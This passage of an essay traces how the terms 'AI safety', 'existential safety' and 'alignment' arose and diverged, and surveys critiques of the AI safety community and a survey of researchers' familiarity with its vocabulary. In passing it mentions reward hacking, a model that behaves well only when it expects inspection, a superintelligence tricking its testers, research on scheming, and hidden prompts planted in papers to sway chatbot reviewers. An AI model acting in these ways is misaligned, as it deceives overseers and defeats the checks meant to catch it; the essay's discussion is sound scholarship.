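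His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It discusses accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. The researchers thought public discussion had dwelt too much on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

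"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster ("negative side effects"). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision ("reward hacking"). It can't ask the staff about every object it picks up, so it has to learn from occasional answers what to throw away ("scalable oversight"). It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket ("safe exploration"). What it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory ("distributional shift").

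Some of these ideas were old ones with new names. In reward hacking, the robot finds an easy solution that satisfies the formal goal but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", which is almost exactly what Bostrom called perverse instantiation. Amodei and colleagues also point out that if designers penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, it will try to stop other people from making changes too. This difficulty was familiar from the debate about off-switches. But the new names referred to problems that machine learning researchers could test on existing systems.

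This definition of safety covers accidents of any severity, from a robot breaking a vase to a machine killing everybody, but excludes intended harm, such as a terrorist's use of AI. The paper lists privacy, security and fairness as separate subjects. It also sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later compared three of the original paper's definitions with real cases to look for what this approach misses.

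### "Existential safety"

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, described the resulting confusion in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that *Concrete Problems* "reads perfectly" even if the reader pretends that existential risk is ridiculous. Meanwhile, people who worried about extinction were using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch had heard several of them say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which must have confused people working on those cars.

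In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used "existential safety" for the narrower subject of existential risk from AI. They knew of no technical research agenda, including MIRI's, that discussed this risk explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons. Computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work might do, and science fiction had put some academics off the subject. Most work that might help prevent extinction was also useful for smaller problems, so authors tended to explain it in terms of those problems.

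Critch and Krueger thought the subjects were related. A technique that makes today's cars safer might also work on much more powerful systems, but if it didn't, it could create a false sense of security. Fairness and accountability, which people often leave out of "safety", might become matters of survival if AI gained enough influence over how the world is run.

They concentrated on extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everybody agrees it matters. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that computer scientists are allergic to vague ideas, and that people can at least tell whether humans still exist. He knew that Bostrom's "existential risk" covered more than extinction, but he wanted to avoid arguments about which other outcomes would be as bad.

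The new term was meant to be more precise, but it soon became broader and acquired three definitions in about three years. In November 2020 Critch himself defined existential safety as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) returns to roughly the sense Bostrom gave "existential risk" in 2002.

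According to Krueger, "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety. That may be true of conversation in his field, but it is not true of published research if the study in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* is right that very few safety papers deal explicitly with extinction.

### From "safety" to "security"

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that writers on AI have since stretched "safety" to include systemic injustice, emotional wellbeing and existential risk. Krueger gives the opposite order, with extinction as the original subject and self-driving cars as the addition. Both accounts can be right, because engineers used the word "safety" long before people concerned about extinction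 started talking about "AI safety".

The British government's AI Safety Institute began with a broad definition of safety. Fearnley and Habli quote its list of "future societal harms", which included manipulation, effects on democracy and biased outputs. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the government's 2023 AI safety summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

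In 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Krueger, one of its founding research directors, blames "some rebranding" of this kind on a campaign against the word "safety". He says the Trump administration and technology interests associated it with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models had made this easier by focusing on racial and gender bias.

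This is one insider's reading, and he does not discuss the government's own reasons. If he is right, the breadth that made "safety" respectable around 2015 also made it easier to attack ten years later. But "security" suggests protection from hackers and terrorists, so it fits less well when a system goes wrong without anybody attacking it, which was the subject of *Concrete Problems*.

### Is AI safety simply the prevention of harm?

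The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think most researchers would agree with this if asked, but that many don't act on it. Some treat the field as the study of catastrophes from future systems and others as a branch of safety engineering, and both views make research on bias or privacy look marginal. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, similarly object that if "safety" refers only to extinction, discrimination by police software seems not to count as a safety matter, even for the people it harms.

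Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have. They say a good definition should explain what the field's main projects have in common, and that adopting it should help to reduce harm.

They argue that the catastrophic definition fails the first requirement because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as much as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. The engineering definition fails because it leaves out theoretical work, such as arguments about instrumental convergence. Their own definition excludes, among other things, research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on justice for people AI has already harmed.

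For the second requirement, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses experts purely by how much harm they can help prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They expect the last two to miss useful work. They also worry about gatekeeping, because two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future superhuman systems would count as doing AI safety.

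Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that extinction would lose only its automatic priority in the unrestricted community. Extinction would still come first if work on it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

The comparison favours the first community too much, because they describe it as already ranking projects by the harm each would prevent. A real community with a broad definition might follow money or fashion, and people who study extinction might have to compete for attention with other complaints about software. The argument about what the projects have in common is stronger, because it depends on what researchers do.

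If Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view were adopted, researchers on social and catastrophic harms would publish in the same places, AI companies would merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders would consider work that never mentions catastrophe. "Existential safety" would no longer be a separate discipline, since they reject that division under any name. Critch agrees that "safety" should be broad, and he has warned colleagues not to get irate with people who care about unfair lending. But he thinks extinction poses problems of its own and needs its own term.

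### Four meanings of "alignment"

People within the field gave "alignment" a second meaning. The reference entry by MIRI's circle used the word for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world. In April 2018 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published a much narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

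This definition concerns the AI's motives. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them has made a mistake if the operator prefers oranges, but it is still aligned. Christiano left out the question of what is actually right. He also left out methods such as locking an AI in a very secure box, because they only limit the damage that bad motives can do. One forum writer, by contrast, counted keeping a murderous AI too stupid to succeed as a central example of alignment research. Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for a machine to "try", or what people want.

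In a 2017 email discussion with several MIRI people, Bensinger suggested that Christiano say "alignment" instead of "control". Christiano meant his definition to match Bensinger's proposal, but later thought he had misunderstood it. The two meanings therefore come partly from a misunderstanding between people who were trying to agree on a term.

Value alignment, Russell's earlier phrase, refers to whether an AI acts in accordance with somebody's values. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger contrasts it with doing what a user intends. A translation app only has to translate when someone asks it to, but an agent that acts on its own initiative must understand its owner's values much better, because the owner may be unable to take back control.

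The fourth meaning spread with language models. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, predicted the next word of text from the internet and did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a few other fruits with their French names, then "apple", and let the model continue the list. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that people could use without these tricks. Researchers who had dismissed the subject now needed it, and they began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Critch calls this "impact alignment", and calls getting a model to *want* to do what people want "intent alignment". The two differ because a willing model can still fail for lack of ability.

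One example shows the differences. Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to translate letters from a fake charity. The model translates well, apart from a few wrong idioms, and the fraudster cheats many people with the letters.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Is the model aligned? |
|---|---|
| Product sense: it does what its user asks | Mostly, though the wrong idioms count against it |
| Christiano's sense: it is trying to do what its operator wants | Yes, if it is really trying; the wrong idioms don't matter |
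| Value alignment: it acts in accordance with someone's values | Perhaps with the fraudster's, but not with the victims' |
| Broad sense: running it has good outcomes | No, although this definition was meant for far more advanced machines |

Even these answers depend on who the operator is. If the operator is the company that built the model, and that company forbids fraud, the model may fail Christiano's test. A model that translated faithfully only when it predicted an inspection would also fail his test, but customers would see nothing wrong with the product.

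"Alignment" may have more than four meanings. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that at least some people call "the alignment problem", including how to make an AI's reasoning intelligible and how to protect human agency. The post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* mentions informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly over whether alignment includes choosing an AI's goals or only making it pursue them. Polls of one person's followers are weak evidence, but followers of someone who writes about alignment should have known the standard definition if there had been one.

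### The argument between Dai and Christiano

Wei Dai, who had been on the Extropians list and SL4, wanted people to return to the broad meaning. He argued that it was older and that Christiano himself had used it in an earlier document, which described alignment as building AI that robustly advances human interests. MIRI had apparently adopted "alignment" as an exact replacement for "Friendliness", which had included working out what people truly value.

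Dai was more concerned about priorities. Under Christiano's definition, an AI that misunderstands human values lacks competence, which makes the problem sound less urgent than bad motives. Dai thought a well-meaning AI could still do enormous damage. It might give people power faster than their morals could adapt, or offer them entertainments too addictive to resist. If they asked it for moral advice, it might give them a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. He also hoped a broad term would remind AI companies that they have obligations beyond making AI that does what people want.

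Christiano replied that the broad definition covers practically everything. Work on AI ethics would count as alignment if it helped future AI turn out well, and so would work that simply made AI more capable. Nearly all researchers believe their work does some good, so nearly all could say they work on alignment. He added that people who defined the word so broadly could not complain when outsiders used it for anything.

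Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the narrow definition as a way of dividing up the work. He argued that an AI trying to help may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction, so researchers can treat an AI's motives as the urgent problem. He expected an AI that was trying to help to realise that it should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it understood people better. Dai asked how it could recognise such actions before it knew what people valued.

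Christiano had the better argument about usefulness, because a definition that excludes almost nothing can't help anyone decide what to study. But Dai had found a real problem with the word, since people who are told that alignment is the world's most urgent problem need to know whether it includes the danger of persuasive bad advice. Christiano conceded that people should not use definitions to make research look unimportant, and regretted having given urgency as a reason for his own definition. He had no strong view about what "alignment" should mean, as long as his narrower problem had a name. Dai later wrote that he seemed to have lost the argument, and began using "AI safety" and "AI x-safety" interchangeably.

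### Does the ambiguity make AI look safer?

Krueger believes that the main confusions over "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. When a company says its model is aligned, he argues, it means only that its staff think so. Finding out whether they are right, which he calls the assurance problem, may be much harder than alignment itself, because companies train their models by trial and error and don't really know what goals the models have. Every model also misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is acceptable, yet people talk as if a model is either aligned or not.

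Success with a tool that waits for the next command is poor evidence about an agent that will run things unsupervised. It is even poorer evidence about a superintelligence, which might trick its testers or might have been built by earlier AIs on entirely different principles. If all these problems were solved, an AI could still faithfully serve a company that cared only about profit, or a group planning a coup.

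Critch had made a related point in 2020. He expected existential risk to come mostly from interactions among AI systems that each served their owners well. Car pollution works in a similar way, since each car does what its driver wants and harms everyone else only slightly, but enough cars can do a great deal of damage. Critch also thought companies would align single AIs with single customers anyway, because it was so profitable. If he was right, we can learn little about the risk he feared most from whether a chatbot obeys its user.

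Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. It sounds much milder than saying that biased software damaged someone's chances of getting a job.

Krueger's list leaves out confusions that exaggerate the danger. For example, a company that describes a chatbot's rudeness as misalignment may lead some readers to imagine a machine plotting against them. He is most convincing where somebody benefits from the mistake, as AI companies clearly do if their customers think "aligned" means "safe".

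Loose terms have also been useful. Critch was not sure the euphemistic use of "AI safety" had been a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to get computer scientists to discuss bad outcomes at all. By 2020, on his very rough impression, at least 30% of the researchers he talked to accepted that AI might destroy humanity, or at least that anything could happen. The term can't explain all of that change, since AI had also improved a great deal, but it did bring people together. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the British institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher, so an institute for existential safety might not have attracted him.

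### The three tests of standardisation

Both terms spread well beyond the group that coined them. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and alignment became a normal part of making commercial language models.

Neither "AI safety" nor "alignment" has one agreed definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus in practice on what counts as AI safety research, and Fearnley and Habli found none on what makes an AI system safe. Christiano and Dai disagree about what "alignment" means.

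"Alignment" comes somewhat closer than "AI safety" to being one word for one concept. It replaced "Friendly AI" and much of the talk of "control", but it now refers to several different problems. "AI safety" also refers to several problems, and people who mean preventing extinction can also use "AGI safety", "x-safety" or "existential safety".

Outsiders can't be blamed for all of this confusion. Christiano and Dai disagreed about "alignment" in 2018, two years before GPT-3, on a forum where nearly everybody knew the earlier texts. Even people who had thought hard about terminology struggled to predict how it would change. In November 2020 Critch considered the narrow meaning of "alignment" relatively unlikely to drift, because it was close to the everyday one. Less than six years later, his co-author Krueger called "alignment" a dangerous word.

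## What interviews and critics say about the community

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who took part in the events, but Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, came to the subject from outside. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people at AI events who were interested in transhumanism and artificial general intelligence, and whom she saw as a tight-knit group on the margins. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into their causes through a grant-maker called the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what the money would do for a group already well placed to have influence.

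### Ahmed's study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) have merged into one "epistemic community". They use that term for a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

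Shazeda Ahmed's team studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice; forecasts about AI; research papers; and prize competitions. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the team started by looking at the Future Fund. The team also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, but describes the team as observing forums, forecasting platforms and prizes, which is quite different from living among the community's members. Ahmed has also interviewed members, though some of those interviews may belong to a second project, on the daily work of people in "alignment". Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced a talk on both projects while they were in progress.

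The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models. On the podcast, Ahmed said that newcomers tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy. He said they read the same few books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. According to him, 80,000 Hours told them which problems were important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

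This explains much better than the one sentence by Burden and colleagues how a vocabulary could spread. A student who wants a grant or a job has a good reason to learn the funder's or employer's terms. Forecasts and prizes may also encourage exact definitions, because somebody has to decide whether a prediction came true or an entry answered the question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists "shared jargon" among the sources of influence that Ahmed and colleagues identified.

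The career sites and campus groups of 2022 don't show how people talked on SL4. Ahmed and colleagues date the community's beginnings to the early 2000s and say it attracted people who wanted to apply ideas about effective altruism, longtermism, artificial general intelligence and existential risk to making AI safer. That date fits SL4, SIAI and Bostrom's 2002 paper, but effective altruism took shape only around 2009, so part of what now holds the community together developed after the community began.

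Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that this network exists and recruits in the way they describe. I'm less convinced that it is "one coherent" epistemic community. They began with a fund that existed partly to promote these ideas and looked at places where its supporters gathered, so they were likely to find people who agreed with one another. They also chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, such as researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present-day harms. Without a comparison, it's hard to say whether safety researchers are more closely knit than other specialists, or how much safety research happens outside the network.

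Their definition also requires shared values, but Ahmed's own recollections cast doubt on whether the community had them. She told Overthink that not all of her interviewees were effective altruists or longtermists. For years she had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. These people evidently shared friends and reading, which would be enough to spread a word but not to ensure that everyone used it in the same sense.

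The study's claims about influence depend on what counts as influence. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. She also says that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms. But Daniel Kalish, whose student thesis also treats AI safety as an epistemic community, found that the community had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He mainly blames the rivalry between the two countries. Both could be right, since media recognition is easier to gain than influence over policy.

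Someone posted the abstract and introduction of the First Monday paper on LessWrong, and the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't see the main point. The poster replied that it wasn't their paper. The remaining comment was about formatting abstracts to make them easier to read, and nobody discussed whether the paper described their own community.

### A separate system for training, funding and publishing

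Some people inside the field also think it is too insular. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. The answers included insularity and too much reliance on abstract reasoning. The interviewer changed the questions along the way, so the answers aren't suited to counting.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, describes how a young researcher can now train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, had about 20 times as many applicants as three years earlier. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism supports many such programmes. Since January 2024, the best known, Open Philanthropy, which had recently renamed itself Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million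 to groups working on advanced AI. Researchers can post their results on LessWrong, then join a non-profit such as METR, which tests the most capable models and has recruited from the AI companies and the movement's funders.

Personal ties make the community even smaller. Many of these researchers live, work and date within a few parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Hiring this way is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that new recruits will probably have read the same things as their colleagues.

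The most specific complaint concerns mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of computer science, say that newcomers from AI safety pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and therefore "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If they are right, one result is duplicate terms, because people who don't know that a method exists will give it a new name.

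Critics also complain that people who already believe in a danger are too quick to see it. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", which means an AI secretly working against its developers. The paper compares this research to the ape language studies of fifty years earlier, which had problems partly because of confirmation bias and insularity. It notes that a small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that they belong to a community that already expected superintelligence soon. The critics want better evidence of the danger because they take it seriously themselves.

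### Why researchers avoided academic venues

David Krueger, who later wrote about the confusion over "alignment", asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, he listed three common answers: they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were all too busy and nobody wanted to publish there.

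Only the first answer is about being a closed group. The second is a lack of training that a university supervisor could have provided, and the third is a complaint nearly anyone makes about writing papers. Surprisingly, none of the three is that academics would have rejected the work. Krueger was summarising what people told him and gave no numbers, so the list doesn't show how common each reason was.

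Yet academics had dismissed the subject for years. Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most of them had written it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who expected that reception had little reason to spend months on a submission. But the contempt was mutual from early on, as when Yudkowsky dismissed Minsky in 2000.

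The researchers also defend skipping outside scrutiny on the grounds that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explained that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing. This argument depends on the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the field will have gained nothing by skipping outside scrutiny, which might have revealed the error.

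Peer review in computer science is also in a poor state. Reviewers work unpaid on dense technical papers, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do the reviewing that ICML, a major machine learning conference, condemned the practice. It also forbade authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make a chatbot review them favourably. Most machine learning researchers now post their papers online before any review, so AI safety researchers are not unusual in doing this.

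LessWrong has advantages over a journal. Anyone can read it for free, and a post may draw a detailed objection within hours. But the people who object have mostly read the same books as the author, and the stricter Alignment Forum admits only people whom existing members trust. The forum also puts outsiders off. Krueger wrote there that some established academics see its bolder claims about rational agents and conclude that its members are very confident but know very little.

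Companies have a different problem from insularity. Their research papers, unlike LessWrong posts, may not show what the researchers wanted to say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through research papers looking for anything unflattering. According to a former researcher there, claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

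Most of the people quoted in the article work on AI safety themselves, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the article provides little evidence of how outsiders see the field. It does suggest that the network's members can criticise it in public and still get paid by it. But Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism.

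### The argument about ideology

A more hostile criticism is about where the ideas came from. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) treats seven movements as one, named after their initials: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes humanity will expand into space and merge with machines), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Émile Torres, a philosopher who wrote about the definition of existential risk in 2015, belonged to the movement for ten years before turning against it.

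Torres told Hendrix that the hope of profit explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions in AI companies, but not why anybody founded companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Torres, DeepMind's founders got that aim from the movement, which taught that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and effective altruism and transhumanism had a similar influence on OpenAI and Anthropic.

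Gebru and Torres also trace the movement's values to twentieth-century British and American eugenicists and say that many of the eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and ableism, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures.

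Their paper and Ahmed's appeared in the same issue of First Monday. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the authors then reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative about the community or too general about people. Metcalf thought such comments reflected pressure not to criticise computer scientists.

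He may well be right, but AI safety researchers say much the same about themselves. They say mainstream reviewers didn't take their subject seriously, so they set up their own outlets and relied on sympathetic colleagues. Sympathetic reviewers are also less likely to notice when a paper generalises too much, which is a serious risk for a paper about seven movements.

### What the archives can test

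The claim that the community descended from transhumanism is largely correct, as SL4's Extropian origins show. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel before co-founding DeepMind. The evidence for his co-founder Demis Hassabis is weaker, because he gave his talk at FHI after the company was founded, so it doesn't show why he started it.

The fear of uncontrollable machines predates the organised transhumanist movement by decades. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. I. J. Good had raised the danger a year earlier. The people on the lists inherited the problem from Wiener and Good and added the hope of becoming posthuman.

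Torres also believes that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. Archives can't show what would have happened otherwise, but I doubt this claim, because Minsky's generation of AI researchers wanted machines with broadly human abilities long before the Extropians list existed.

The link to eugenics has some support in the texts. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible threats to humanity's future. The worry is that less gifted people will have more children, though Bostrom expected other technologies to make the matter irrelevant first. *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, which Ahmed, on Overthink, called a eugenicist thought experiment.

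None of this shows that such prejudices are widespread among people who build AI today. Checking that would take surveys, hiring records or internal documents. Torres concedes that many employees of these companies either reject the ideology or don't know how close they are to it, and mentions friends at DeepMind who are critical of it. Ahmed's examples of biased software don't show it either. They include hiring systems that learned from the CVs of white men and face recognition that led the police to the wrong person. Software like that can discriminate because of its training data, whatever its makers think about the far future.

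### Does a bad origin make an idea wrong?

Even if the whole account of descent were true, it wouldn't tell us whether superintelligence is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which statisticians still use. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on facts about research and machines, regardless of who raises the question.

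The archives also show people from the same community reaching opposite conclusions, as Lorrey and Leitl did on the Extropians list and Hanson and Yudkowsky did on their blog. So the ideology, if that is the right word, didn't determine its adherents' beliefs about AI.

Torres reports that left-wing transhumanists have replied that the left has no comparably attractive vision of the future, and told Hendrix that they may be partly right. Burrell declines to offer a rival vision. She would rather use AI for particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can more easily understand and control a system built for a single task. This is a reasonable argument against building AGI, and it doesn't depend on any history of eugenics.

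The history does matter for the definitions. Torres points out that transhumanist writers use "humanity" to include whatever descendants we might have, so our own species could disappear without this counting as "human extinction". Bostrom's 2002 definition, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", supports this point. Most people who hear that someone wants to prevent human extinction will assume it means keeping people like themselves around.

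This is a serious failure to communicate with outsiders, and a politician who discovered it would understandably feel misled. But some critics also misstate the term. Metcalf told Hendrix that for this community existential risk is "humans continuing to exist". Under Bostrom's definition, existential disasters include both a permanent failure to go beyond the human condition and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Critch and Krueger deliberately concentrated on extinction in the everyday sense, so a reader who applied Metcalf's version to them would get their position backwards.

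### Closer reading and fieldwork

Ahmed and her colleagues asked people who work on alignment what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. Ahmed's model is the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who in the 1980s and 1990s studied the builders of "expert systems", programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. Forsythe wanted to know what these people were doing when they said they were doing AI. Two researchers who define "alignment" the same way may do unrelated work, and a comparison of published definitions would miss this.

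Mollie Gleiberman, whose research Ahmed recommended on Overthink, compares what effective altruists present to the public with what the movement's core cares about. In Ahmed's summary, "public" effective altruism covers widely acceptable causes such as animal welfare and preventing pandemics, while the "core" contains more contestable ideas, including the danger that AI could kill everyone. Ahmed describes the acceptable causes as a Trojan horse for the contestable ones.

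This could explain why newcomers and long-standing members sometimes use the same words differently. But there is a less sinister explanation for at least some of the pattern. According to Transformer, effective altruism began as a small community that mostly donated kidneys and paid for malaria nets and deworming, and AI became its top priority later. People who changed their minds over ten years can look like people who concealed their aims from the start. Dated documents from inside the movement could help to distinguish a change of mind from concealment if they show what leading members were telling one another while they raised money for nets.

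Fieldwork can also find what people deliberately leave out of the written record. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes about the Bay Area community, describes a man called Adrian who likes to think about consciousness and whether moral truths exist. He raised these subjects at parties, got strange looks, and learned to keep quiet. He develops his ideas through free association, parables and anecdotes, but feels pressure to hide this because it doesn't fit LessWrong's norms of reasoning. One vignette can't show how common his experience is. But if many members do the same, the forum's archive makes them look more alike than they are, because it contains only the versions of their ideas that they rewrote to fit in.

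## Whether the vocabulary reached other researchers

The fieldwork by Ahmed and colleagues shows how members of the community learn its terms, but not how many other AI researchers know them. Surveys and counts of published papers are better evidence for that, but nearly all of this evidence covers the years after 2014.

### Which terms AI researchers know

Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when they expect human-level AI and how likely a catastrophe is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. About two thirds of the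 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

Each person rated four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

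| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0 |
| AI alignment problem | 33 | 30 |
| Markov random fields | 41 | 44 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43 | 26 |
| Scalable oversight | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77 | 80 |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

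"Alignment" was much better known, with 47% of respondents knowing the alignment problem well or fairly well, against 8% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. More respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the standard idea of training a model to make as few errors as possible on example data, than with the alignment problem. The comparison between the safety terms is a little unfair, though, because Field chose them to range from general to highly specialised.

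These ratings are also self-reported. Someone who thinks "alignment" means getting a chatbot to follow instructions and someone who thinks it means making the future go well could both honestly tick "Know it well". One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", which sounds like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but his thesis is about intelligence and goals.

Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea it describes, that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

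### Does learning the terms make people more concerned?

Most respondents (78% according to the abstract, 77% according to the results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both statements.

The least concerned people tended to be the least familiar with safety terms. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, explaining about 5% of the variation in answers.

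Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlation can't establish this. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and so learn the terms. Taking a job in AI safety would also make someone both more familiar with the terms and more likely to know worried colleagues. Even a few safety researchers could strengthen the correlation in a sample this small. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

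In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even very different texts had similar effects.

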